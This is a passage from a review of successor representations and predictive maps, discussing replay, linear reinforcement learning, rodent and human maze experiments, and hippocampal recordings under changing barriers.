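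| Method | New reward | Detour | New best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor predictions from direct experience | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Successor predictions recomputed from single steps | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Successor predictions with enough replay | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Successor predictions with too little replay | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Dyna-Q with enough replay | Passes | Passes | Passes |
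| Dyna-Q with too little replay | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Both repairs rely on a record of single steps, so an agent that passes the detour test this way has in effect kept a model of the dynamics alongside its successor predictions. Those predictions help mainly when time is short, because they let the agent adapt to new rewards without replay.

An experiment could test this by shortening people's rest periods or distracting them during rest. Either change should make it harder for them to adapt to changed paths and policies, but not to changed rewards. Tests of transition revaluation have found that people adapt less well to changed paths and policies than to changed rewards, but these tests did not manipulate replay.

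### Patching predictions after a barrier

Replay corrects the predictions a little at a time. Piray and Daw show that an agent can also correct all of them in one operation. The operation is easiest to see with an ordinary successor representation. Suppose the agent finds that room A now always leads to Y. Its prediction error at A is

δ = 1_A + γM(Y, ·) − M(A, ·)

where 1_A has a one in the position for A and zeros elsewhere. Ordinary temporal-difference learning uses this error to update only the row for A. The patch applies it to every state s, in proportion to how strongly that state predicts a visit to A:

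M(s, ·) ← M(s, ·) + M(s, A)δ

If the agent can return to A later, it must first divide δ by 1 − δ(A), where δ(A) is the entry of δ for A. In the two-corridor maze, δ is −0.9 for X and +0.9 for Y. In the row for going left, the entry for A is 0.9, so the entry for X falls by 0.81 to zero and the entry for Y rises from zero to 0.81, both exactly right. If fifty squares of corridor lead to A, the same operation corrects all fifty. With 1,000 states, it takes about a million multiplications, while inverting the whole matrix again takes about a billion. A barrier that affects several states needs one correction for each state.

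The patched predictions still assume the agent's old choices, so Piray and Daw combine the patch with a different kind of prediction. In their method, linear reinforcement learning, the agent has a default policy π_d, such as choosing each available move equally often. It pays a cost for departing from the default. If π(s′ | s) is the probability with which it chooses to move from s to s′, the cost in state s is

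λ Σₛ′ π(s′ | s) log(π(s′ | s)/π_d(s′ | s))

where λ sets how much the cost matters compared with reward. With this cost, the best achievable values v satisfy

exp(v(s)/λ) = exp(r(s)/λ) Σₛ′ π_d(s′ | s) exp(v(s′)/λ)

The usual equation for optimal values contains a maximum over actions, so the best choice now depends on the best choice at every later step. Piray and Daw's model replaces the maximum with a weighted sum, which lets the agent solve for all the values at once using a stored matrix they call the default representation. The matrix depends on the default policy and on the penalties along the way, but not on the rewards at the goals.

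In the maze with the door to Z, suppose the rewards are 1 in X, 10 in Y and 15 in Z. Ignoring discounting, an agent whose successor predictions assume the old policy values going left at 1, because it expects to continue to X. If its predictions assume random choices instead, it values left at the average of 1 and 15, which is 8. Both agents go right for 10. With λ = 1 and a default policy that picks X and Z equally often, linear reinforcement learning values room A at

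log(½e¹ + ½e¹⁵) = 14.3

so the agent correctly goes left. The missing 0.7 is the cost of always choosing the door when the default would choose it half the time.

In Piray and Daw's simulations, the method solved Tolman's latent learning task and the policy test using one stored matrix. It solved the detour task after a single patch to that matrix. It also found the shortest route between every pair of squares in a 10-by-10 maze. The simulations show that such a system could produce flexible behaviour, but they do not show that rats or people have one.

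The default policy can also cause errors. If it slowly adapts to the agent's habits, an agent trained for a long time with the goal in one room of a four-room maze still enters that room after the goal has moved to another.

The method also assumes that the agent controls where each action leads, which can be dangerous when outcomes are random. For example, with a 30 per cent chance of falling and λ = 1, it values the icy route at log(0.7e¹⁰ + 0.3e⁻¹⁰⁰) = 9.6, as if the walker could avoid falling by accepting a small penalty. The route's true average value is −23. Piray and Daw describe a similar failure and suggest that people either make such mistakes or fall back on slower planning.

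*Default Feature Representations of the Cognitive Map* (Bazarjani and Piray, 2026) splits the predictions further, into features that stay the same across environments and a part that describes the current one. After a barrier appears, the agent can relearn the second part from observed steps. In the paper's simulations, it planned about as well as an agent told exactly what had changed.

### The Tartarus maze

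de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, put rats and people through the same long series of detours and shortcuts. Nine rats ran on a raised floor of 100 square tiles, two metres on each side. Eighteen people moved through a virtual copy, with fog that hid everything except the neighbouring tiles and a black wall that served as a landmark. Both groups first learned to reach an unmarked goal on the complete floor, for chocolate milk or money. The researchers then removed tiles to create gaps. They tested 25 layouts in a row, with ten trials of 45 seconds in each and a different starting point every time.

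People reached the goal more often than rats and took more direct routes, but the two species tended to spend time in the same places (correlation 0.67). Both improved over the ten trials in each layout.

The researchers compared each animal and person with three artificial agents: a model-free agent, a successor agent that learned from direct experience, and a planner. The planner had a map of the tiles, corrected it whenever it came next to a changed tile, and searched for the shortest route to the goal. The comparison used several methods:

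1. They made each agent follow the recorded paths and calculated how likely it would have been to make the same moves.
2. They let the agents move freely, after training them on the same individual's earlier paths, and compared which layouts were hardest.
3. They compared the shapes of the agents' routes with the recorded ones, and measured the distance between them.

| Measure | Rats | People |
|---|---|---|
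| Trials in which the successor agent best predicted the moves | 60% | 70% |
| Agent whose difficulties with the layouts were most similar | Successor agent and planner about equal | Successor agent |
| Agent with the closest routes overall | Successor agent | Successor agent |
| Agent with the closest routes in a layout's last five trials | Successor agent | Successor agent |

In the first five trials of a new layout, people's routes were closest to the planner's. The model-free agent was the worst match for both species on almost every measure.

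### Relearning within the session

The successor agent had no replay and couldn't recompute its predictions from single steps. It entered each layout with predictions from the previous one, initially made mistakes much like the model-free agent's, and learned to avoid dead ends after a few trials. It also used eligibility traces to correct its predictions for earlier tiles, but with γ = 0.9, its settings correct a tile five steps back by only about 2 per cent as much as the current one. Its success therefore came from relearning while it walked. Its close match to rats and people suggests that they also needed to relearn, and gives no evidence that stored predictions stay useful without new experience.

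Other agents that learn gradually might match the behavior of rats and people as well as the successor agent did. The planner in the study never forgot a tile it had seen and always found the shortest route on its map, so it did better at the task than the rats, and than the people in the early trials. A planner that forgot some gaps, or needed to see them several times, would also repeat old routes for a while, but de Cothi and colleagues didn't test one. The successor agent also learned from each individual's paths, so it could pick up a person's habits, such as walking around the left side, which the planner couldn't.

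The change in people's behaviour from early to late trials is also hard to interpret. de Cothi and colleagues suggest that people switch to stored predictions once they know a layout, because planning takes more effort. But the starting points in later trials also required longer and more winding routes, so the change may reflect the routes rather than practice.

However, Russek and colleagues cite another experiment with a changing maze, by Dylan Simon and Nathaniel Daw, in which successor predictions learned from direct experience fitted people's choices less well than planning did. In the Tartarus maze, the barriers stayed in place for ten trials, which gave people time to relearn. De Cothi and colleagues expect people to behave more like planners when a maze changes faster or when they can see more of it.

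### Mice that avoid a missing wall

In *Mice identify subgoal locations through an action-driven mapping process*, Shamash, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested how mice escape after an obstacle disappears. Mice spent 20 minutes exploring a round platform with a shelter on one side and an obstacle in the middle. The researchers then removed the obstacle and played a frightening sound when a mouse was on the far side from the shelter. The direct way to the shelter was now open, but in 42 per cent of escapes the mice first ran to where the edge of the obstacle had been.

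The researchers wanted to know which experiences led the mice to memorise this location. While exploring, mice often ran straight towards the obstacle's edge. A laser that activated part of the motor system could stop these runs and turn the mouse aside without reducing how much it explored overall. Each group in the table had eight mice.

| Runs the laser interrupted during exploration | Escapes towards the missing edge |
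|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| All runs to the edge | 13% |
| Runs to the edge, after two crossings without the laser | 65% |
| Runs from the edge to the shelter | 55% |
| Runs to the edge that began in the danger zone | 63% |

The mice therefore had to run to the edge themselves, and seeing and exploring the obstacle was not enough. But one or two runs were enough, and these could start from a different place than the later escape. This doesn't fit a habit built up by repeating one successful movement. Each group had only 19 to 26 escapes, but the difference between 42 and 13 per cent was statistically significant.

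Shamash and colleagues then simulated several agents. Unlike the mice, a planner that immediately updated its map ran straight to the shelter 94 per cent of the time after the obstacle disappeared. The successor agent kept going around the missing obstacle, as did a model-free agent and a second planner that updated its map slowly because it relied on its last 15 observations of each connection. An animal that uses an outdated route may only be learning slowly, so the route doesn't show what the animal stores.

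An earlier experiment helped distinguish the agents. Mice explored the obstacle without a shelter present, and the shelter appeared only after the obstacle was gone. The mice then ran straight to the shelter. The successor agent still ran around the missing obstacle every time, because it had learned that route without needing a reward. That ability produces latent learning, but here it made the agent a poor match for the mice. The slow planner made the same mistake, while the model-free agent never reached the shelter.

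The only agent that matched the mice in all the conditions Shamash and colleagues simulated was one that combined two systems. The first slowly learned the values of moves between whole regions of the platform, without separating predictions from rewards. The second found a direct route when the first could not provide a useful one. Shamash and colleagues designed this agent after seeing the results and matched it to just four conditions. They note that the second system need not be a planner, since an instinct to run straight towards a known shelter would produce the same escapes.

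For a mouse escaping from a real predator, the first run matters most. These mice spent 2 to 30 minutes on the open platform before an escape, and many still took the longer route.

### How exploration affects later learning

Rats that explore a maze without food can learn more than its layout. Menezes and colleagues review two older experiments in which the benefit of exploring depended on how the rats had explored. In the first, some rats explored until they reached the empty place where food would later appear. Others explored for the same length of time, but the experimenters removed them from wherever they were. The first group later learned faster, and both groups did better than rats that hadn't explored.

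In the second experiment, rats had to find a hidden platform in a pool of water. Rats that had previously stood on a platform in the right place found it fastest. Rats that had stood on a platform in the wrong place were slower at first than rats that had only been in a different pool, but soon became faster than them.

Successor predictions could explain this pattern because they depend on the agent's past behaviour. Menezes and colleagues simulated agents that explored for 50 trials without reward and then had 50 trials with it. When exploration always ended at the future goal, the agent's predictions near the goal came to resemble those of an agent trained with rewards. When exploration ended at the wrong place, the predictions were biased towards that place. Agents with successor predictions then learned at different speeds, in roughly the same order as the rats. A neural-network version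 of Dyna-Q showed no such differences.

Predictions learned without rewards can therefore still favour one goal over another. However, the simulations probably exaggerate how much of this bias comes from the routes. Only agents whose exploration ended at a fixed place replayed a step from that place to itself, which the researchers added to represent the time that rats spent confined at the end of a trial. In a separate test, removing these extra replays made learning slower and less stable, so they may account for part of the advantage over agents that explored freely.

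## Neural recordings of predictive maps

A rat that keeps taking an outdated route may be relying on stored successor predictions, or it may have a map that it updates slowly. Brain recordings can help distinguish these explanations, though each kind tests a different claim. Recordings from single cells in moving rats and mice test whether the brain represents successor predictions at all. Brain imaging during choice tasks tests whether people use such predictions. Recordings in mazes with movable doors or barriers test whether the predictions let an animal choose well after the dynamics change.

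### Place cells as predictions

The hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, contains place cells, each of which fires mainly when the animal is in one part of its environment, called the cell's place field. In *The hippocampus as a predictive map*, Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman (2017) propose that a place cell signals where the animal is likely to be soon, rather than where it is now, as in the traditional view. In their theory, a cell with preferred place s′ fires in state s at a rate proportional to M(s, s′), the expected discounted number of visits to s′ starting from s. The activity of all the cells at one place then corresponds to a row of M, and the activity of one cell across all places corresponds to a column.

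This theory predicts ordinary round place fields in an animal that wanders freely in an open room, but skewed fields in one that follows habitual routes. Suppose a rat always runs from left to right along a track, and γ is 0.9 per step. The cell for position 5 fires at its full rate there, at 0.9 of that rate in position 4, at 0.81 in position 3, and not at all in position 6. Its field therefore stretches against the direction of travel. Mehta and colleagues had recorded such a skew in 2000, in rats trained to run one way.

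The theory also predicts that barriers distort place fields, because an animal can't quickly get from one side to the other. In the two-corridor maze, the cell for room X should fire in room A as long as A leads to X. Once the animal has learned that the paths were swapped, the cell should stop firing in A and start firing in B.

Stachenfeld and colleagues compared their theory with two simpler models. In one, a cell's firing depends on the straight-line distance to its preferred place, and in the other, it depends on the shortest walkable distance. The second model also accounts for barriers, so only the skew distinguishes it from a predictive map.

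They then simulated several published experiments. In a detour maze that Alvernhe and colleagues used in 2011, fields near a new barrier changed more than distant ones, as the theory predicts. In a ring-shaped pool with a hidden platform, the segment with the platform had the most fields centred on it, and the segment before it had the second most. The simulations reproduced this pattern too, but they also predicted larger fields near the platform, whereas the real fields there were about the same size as elsewhere. *A predictive map learned from diverse entorhinal inputs* (2026) adds input from reward-sensitive cells to explain why fields cluster near rewards.

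The theory also covers grid cells, which lie in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex and fire at regularly spaced locations. Stachenfeld and colleagues suggest that these cells encode the eigenvectors of M, a set of patterns from which the brain could rebuild a smoother version of the predictions. However, Dordek and colleagues had already obtained grid-like patterns from simulated place cells with plain round fields, so grid patterns are weak evidence that place cells encode predictions.

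### Longer predictions in the subiculum

*Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping* (Bennett, de Cothi and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to the subiculum, the main output region of the hippocampus. Many cells there fire along walls, and some fire in corners. Bennett and colleagues attribute these responses to how the animals move. Rats and mice run along walls and linger in corners, so being at one point on a wall predicts being further along it soon. In the standard explanation, the boundary vector cell model, each cell responds to a wall at a particular distance and direction.

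One study simulated place cells, treated their activity as features, and learned successor features along the paths of real animals. It compared the results with three sets of recordings from the subiculum, two made with electrodes and one with calcium imaging, covering nine rats and five mice. It also used recordings from eight rats of CA1, a part of the hippocampus that sends signals to the subiculum.

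To compare whole populations, they divided each cell's firing map into nine squares and calculated how similar the squares were to each other. The table shows how well each model's average pattern of similarities correlated with the pattern in the recordings.

| Model | Subiculum | CA1 |
|---|---|---|
| Successor features learned from real paths | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Successor features learned from random paths | 0.85 | 0.87 |
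| Simulated place cells without predictions | 0.79 | 0.81 |

In the subiculum, successor features learned from real paths fitted the data significantly better than those learned from random paths (p = 0.018) and better than place cells without predictions (p < 0.001). In CA1, neither difference was significant. The study supports a predictive map in the subiculum but gives little support for one in CA1, where much of the original evidence came from. However, CA1 provided only 311 firing maps, compared with 2,425 from the subiculum, and animals have weaker habits in an open box than on a track.

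The comparison with the boundary vector cell model is harder to judge because the test for boundary responses measures how well that model fits, so all of the model's own cells passed. Of the 1,285 recorded cells, 41.1 per cent passed, compared with 35.6 per cent of the successor features. The paper reports 13.9 per cent for the simulated place cells, but its count of 287 out of 1,200 is 23.9 per cent.

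The location of the responses is better evidence. Real boundary cells and successor features both mostly preferred nearby walls and directions at right angles to them. The standard boundary model instead spreads its preferences evenly over distances and directions, but modellers chose that even spread, and a boundary model with uneven preferences might fit just as well.

In the subiculum, fields near walls also shifted against the direction the animal mostly ran, with a weak correlation of −0.22. In CA1, the correlation was −0.11 and not significant. With only 147 and 105 cells, this difference between the regions could easily be due to chance.

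Bennett and colleagues also found that the discount factor that best fitted each cell was typically about 0.995 in the subiculum and 0.9 in CA1. The model takes 10 to 12 steps per second, so these values correspond to prediction horizons of about 20 seconds and 1 second. Corner responses and long fields along walls appeared in the model mainly at the longer horizon. To imitate the connection between the regions, the researchers fed short-horizon predictions into a second stage with the long horizon. This version reproduced both boundary cells and corner cells, but their shares of 72 and 18 per cent were well above the 41 and 7 per cent in real recordings.

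A longer horizon also makes predictions more vulnerable to changes in the dynamics. A place 10 seconds ahead still has a weight of about 0.6 when γ is 0.995, but almost none when γ is 0.9. If someone blocks the way there, many predictions in the subiculum should become wrong, while those in CA1 should barely change.

### Predictions at the moment of choice

Firing patterns recorded while an animal explores can't establish that it uses them to decide. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2021), in *Neural evidence for the successor representation in choice evaluation*, used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. In their task, successor predictions would give people specific wrong expectations about what happens several steps later, and so lead to specific wrong choices. While participants evaluated their options, the researchers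 used activity in sensory cortex to decode which states they expected. The predicted wrong choices occurred together with the predicted wrong expectations. In the two-corridor maze, a similar result would be brain activity representing room X in someone who wrongly goes left after the paths have swapped.

This is the most direct evidence that people use successor predictions, because it links the predictions to choices in the same task. The link is correlational, since the researchers measured the predictions without altering them. The result also counts against the idea that such predictions keep choices correct after a change, because the decoded predictions were wrong and accompanied errors.

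Other imaging results are less specific. A reviewer of *Successor-like representation guides the prediction of future events*, a study of human visual cortex and hippocampus, pointed out that its design couldn't distinguish successor predictions from a model that stores each individual step. Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2024) trained people on several tasks with different rewards, then gave them new tasks. Participants' choices resembled generalized policy improvement with successor features more than model-based planning. During the new tasks, the researchers could decode the best solutions to the old tasks from two areas of cortex, including part of the prefrontal cortex. This suggests that people reuse stored solutions when rewards change, but these solutions are policies, and decoding them doesn't show that the brain also stores their successor features.

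It is also unclear how the brain would turn these predictions into actions. In their earlier work on grid mazes, Russek and colleagues suggest that connections from the hippocampus to the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward learning, could store the reward weights. They consider the prefrontal cortex another possible site for the predictions.

Tsurumi and Morita (2025), in *A neural network model combining the successor representation and actor-critic methods*, note that earlier neural models of how the brain learns M did not examine how it uses M to select actions. In their model, a recurrent network learns M, a critic uses M to estimate values, and an actor uses M to learn which actions to prefer. In simulated mazes, giving M to the actor sped up learning more than giving it to the critic. But the actor stores its own preferences, so it must relearn them when rewards move, even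 if M is still accurate. Tsurumi and Morita tested this by swapping a reward and a punishment without moving the walls.

### Learning rules that ignore order

The brain also needs a way to learn M from the activity of connected cells. *Rapid learning of predictive maps with STDP and theta phase precession* (2023) and *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* (2023) show in simulations that cells could learn M through spike-timing-dependent plasticity. Under this rule, a connection grows stronger when the sending cell fires shortly before the receiving one, so the cells' activity comes to predict what usually follows.

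But in CA3, a part of the hippocampus whose cells connect heavily with each other, some connections seem to grow stronger whichever cell fires first. Keck, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of symmetry in local learning rules on predictive neural representations*, worked out what such a rule would learn. If α is the strength of learning from the true order of events and β the strength of learning from the reverse order, the network learns successor predictions for the transition matrix

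T_learned = (α T_forward + β T_backward)/(α + β)

Here T_forward contains the animal's actual transition probabilities, and T_backward contains the probabilities of where it came from. If α and β are equal, each journey has the same predicted probability in both directions.

This can help an animal reach new goals. Suppose a rat has always run clockwise around a ring of 12 rooms, and food appears two rooms away in the anticlockwise direction. With ordinary successor predictions, the rat takes the long way round, because by its usual route the clockwise neighbour is nine steps from the food and the anticlockwise neighbour is eleven. With symmetric predictions, it goes anticlockwise and arrives in two steps. But if the doors between the rooms open only clockwise, a rat using symmetric predictions goes to a door it can't open.

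In Keck and colleagues' simulations, symmetric predictions likewise worked better for new targets when movement was possible in both directions, and worse when it wasn't. In their model, place fields also shifted less along a track in CA3 cells than in CA1 cells, as in recordings. A place field with little skew may therefore still come from predictive learning. Symmetric predictions can also be wrong about the dynamics before anything in the environment changes.

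### Locked doors and moving barriers

In *Hippocampal place cells encode global location but not connectivity*, Duvelle, Grieves and colleagues (2021) tested the theory's prediction about blocked paths. Five rats moved between four boxes by pushing doors, which the researchers could lock in one or both directions without changing how they looked. The rats learned which doors were locked and pushed them less from the first quarter of the session. Yet the place fields of 422 cells in CA1 showed no effect of the locks. Of the 56 cells with a field near a door locked both ways, three changed in a way that could reflect the lock, which is no more than expected from ordinary variation between sessions.

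This experiment suggests another explanation for Alvernhe and colleagues' detour maze results. A new barrier adds a wall and changes how the animal moves, and either could alter nearby fields even if the cells don't predict anything. Duvelle and colleagues kept the walls in place and compared only periods when the rats were foraging. Their result doesn't decisively refute the predictive map theory, because most fields didn't extend through the doors even when the doors were open, so locking a door could cut off few of them. The researchers also suggest that the theory might work better when animals follow repetitive routes.

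Averages over many cells could also hide small changes. *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay* (2025) examined recordings from rats in a four-room maze whose doors lock partway through. It reports that new place fields emerged after the rats' place cells had replayed a path to a recently locked door.

Replay occurs when an animal pauses and its place cells fire in rapid sequences that trace paths through the environment. In *Flexible rerouting of hippocampal replay sequences around changing barriers*, Widloski and Foster (2022) recorded replay and place fields together in four rats that searched for chocolate in a square arena with nine wells. Before each session, the researchers put six transparent barriers in a new arrangement, chosen from 924 possibilities.

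The replays adapted quickly. In 27 of 31 sessions with barriers, they fitted the current arrangement better than at least 95 per cent of the other arrangements, even though the rats had experienced dozens of conflicting ones. Most place fields stayed where they were. Between neighbouring sessions, individual cells kept similar firing maps in 58 per cent of comparisons, and population activity was stable at 87 per cent of locations. Activity during pauses still conformed to the barriers when the researchers analysed only the stable cells.

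The less stable cells changed mainly near barriers that had moved, and tended to regain their old fields when the barriers were moved back. A predictive map could produce this pattern, but so could cells that respond to nearby objects. The less stable cells' fields also took longer to settle within a session than those of the stable cells, so they are unlikely to explain how replay adapted so quickly.

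Replay rerouted while most place fields stayed the same, so the rats must have stored the new connections in some form other than place fields. A separate planning process could use that record. Replay could also retrain successor predictions stored elsewhere in the brain, so these recordings don't rule such predictions out.

It is less certain that the rats used replay to choose their routes. They were more likely to visit the well with the predictable reward after a replay that ended there, and replays matched their next path better than their last one. But *The time course and organization of hippocampal replay* (Mallory, Widloski and Foster, 2025) found that after an animal stops, replays avoid its recent path. This could make replays point towards the future even if they don't help the animal plan. Damage to the hippocampus does impair the ability to find detours, but it disrupts place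 fields as well as replay.

Researchers also don't know where the brain stores the new connections. Widloski and Foster suggest that they could be stored in the connections between place cells or in other regions that influence replay. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* (2023) uses Piray and Daw's default representation to reproduce replay of paths that don't cross barriers. However, the modellers gave the agent the new barrier positions, so the simulation doesn't explain how a rat learns them.
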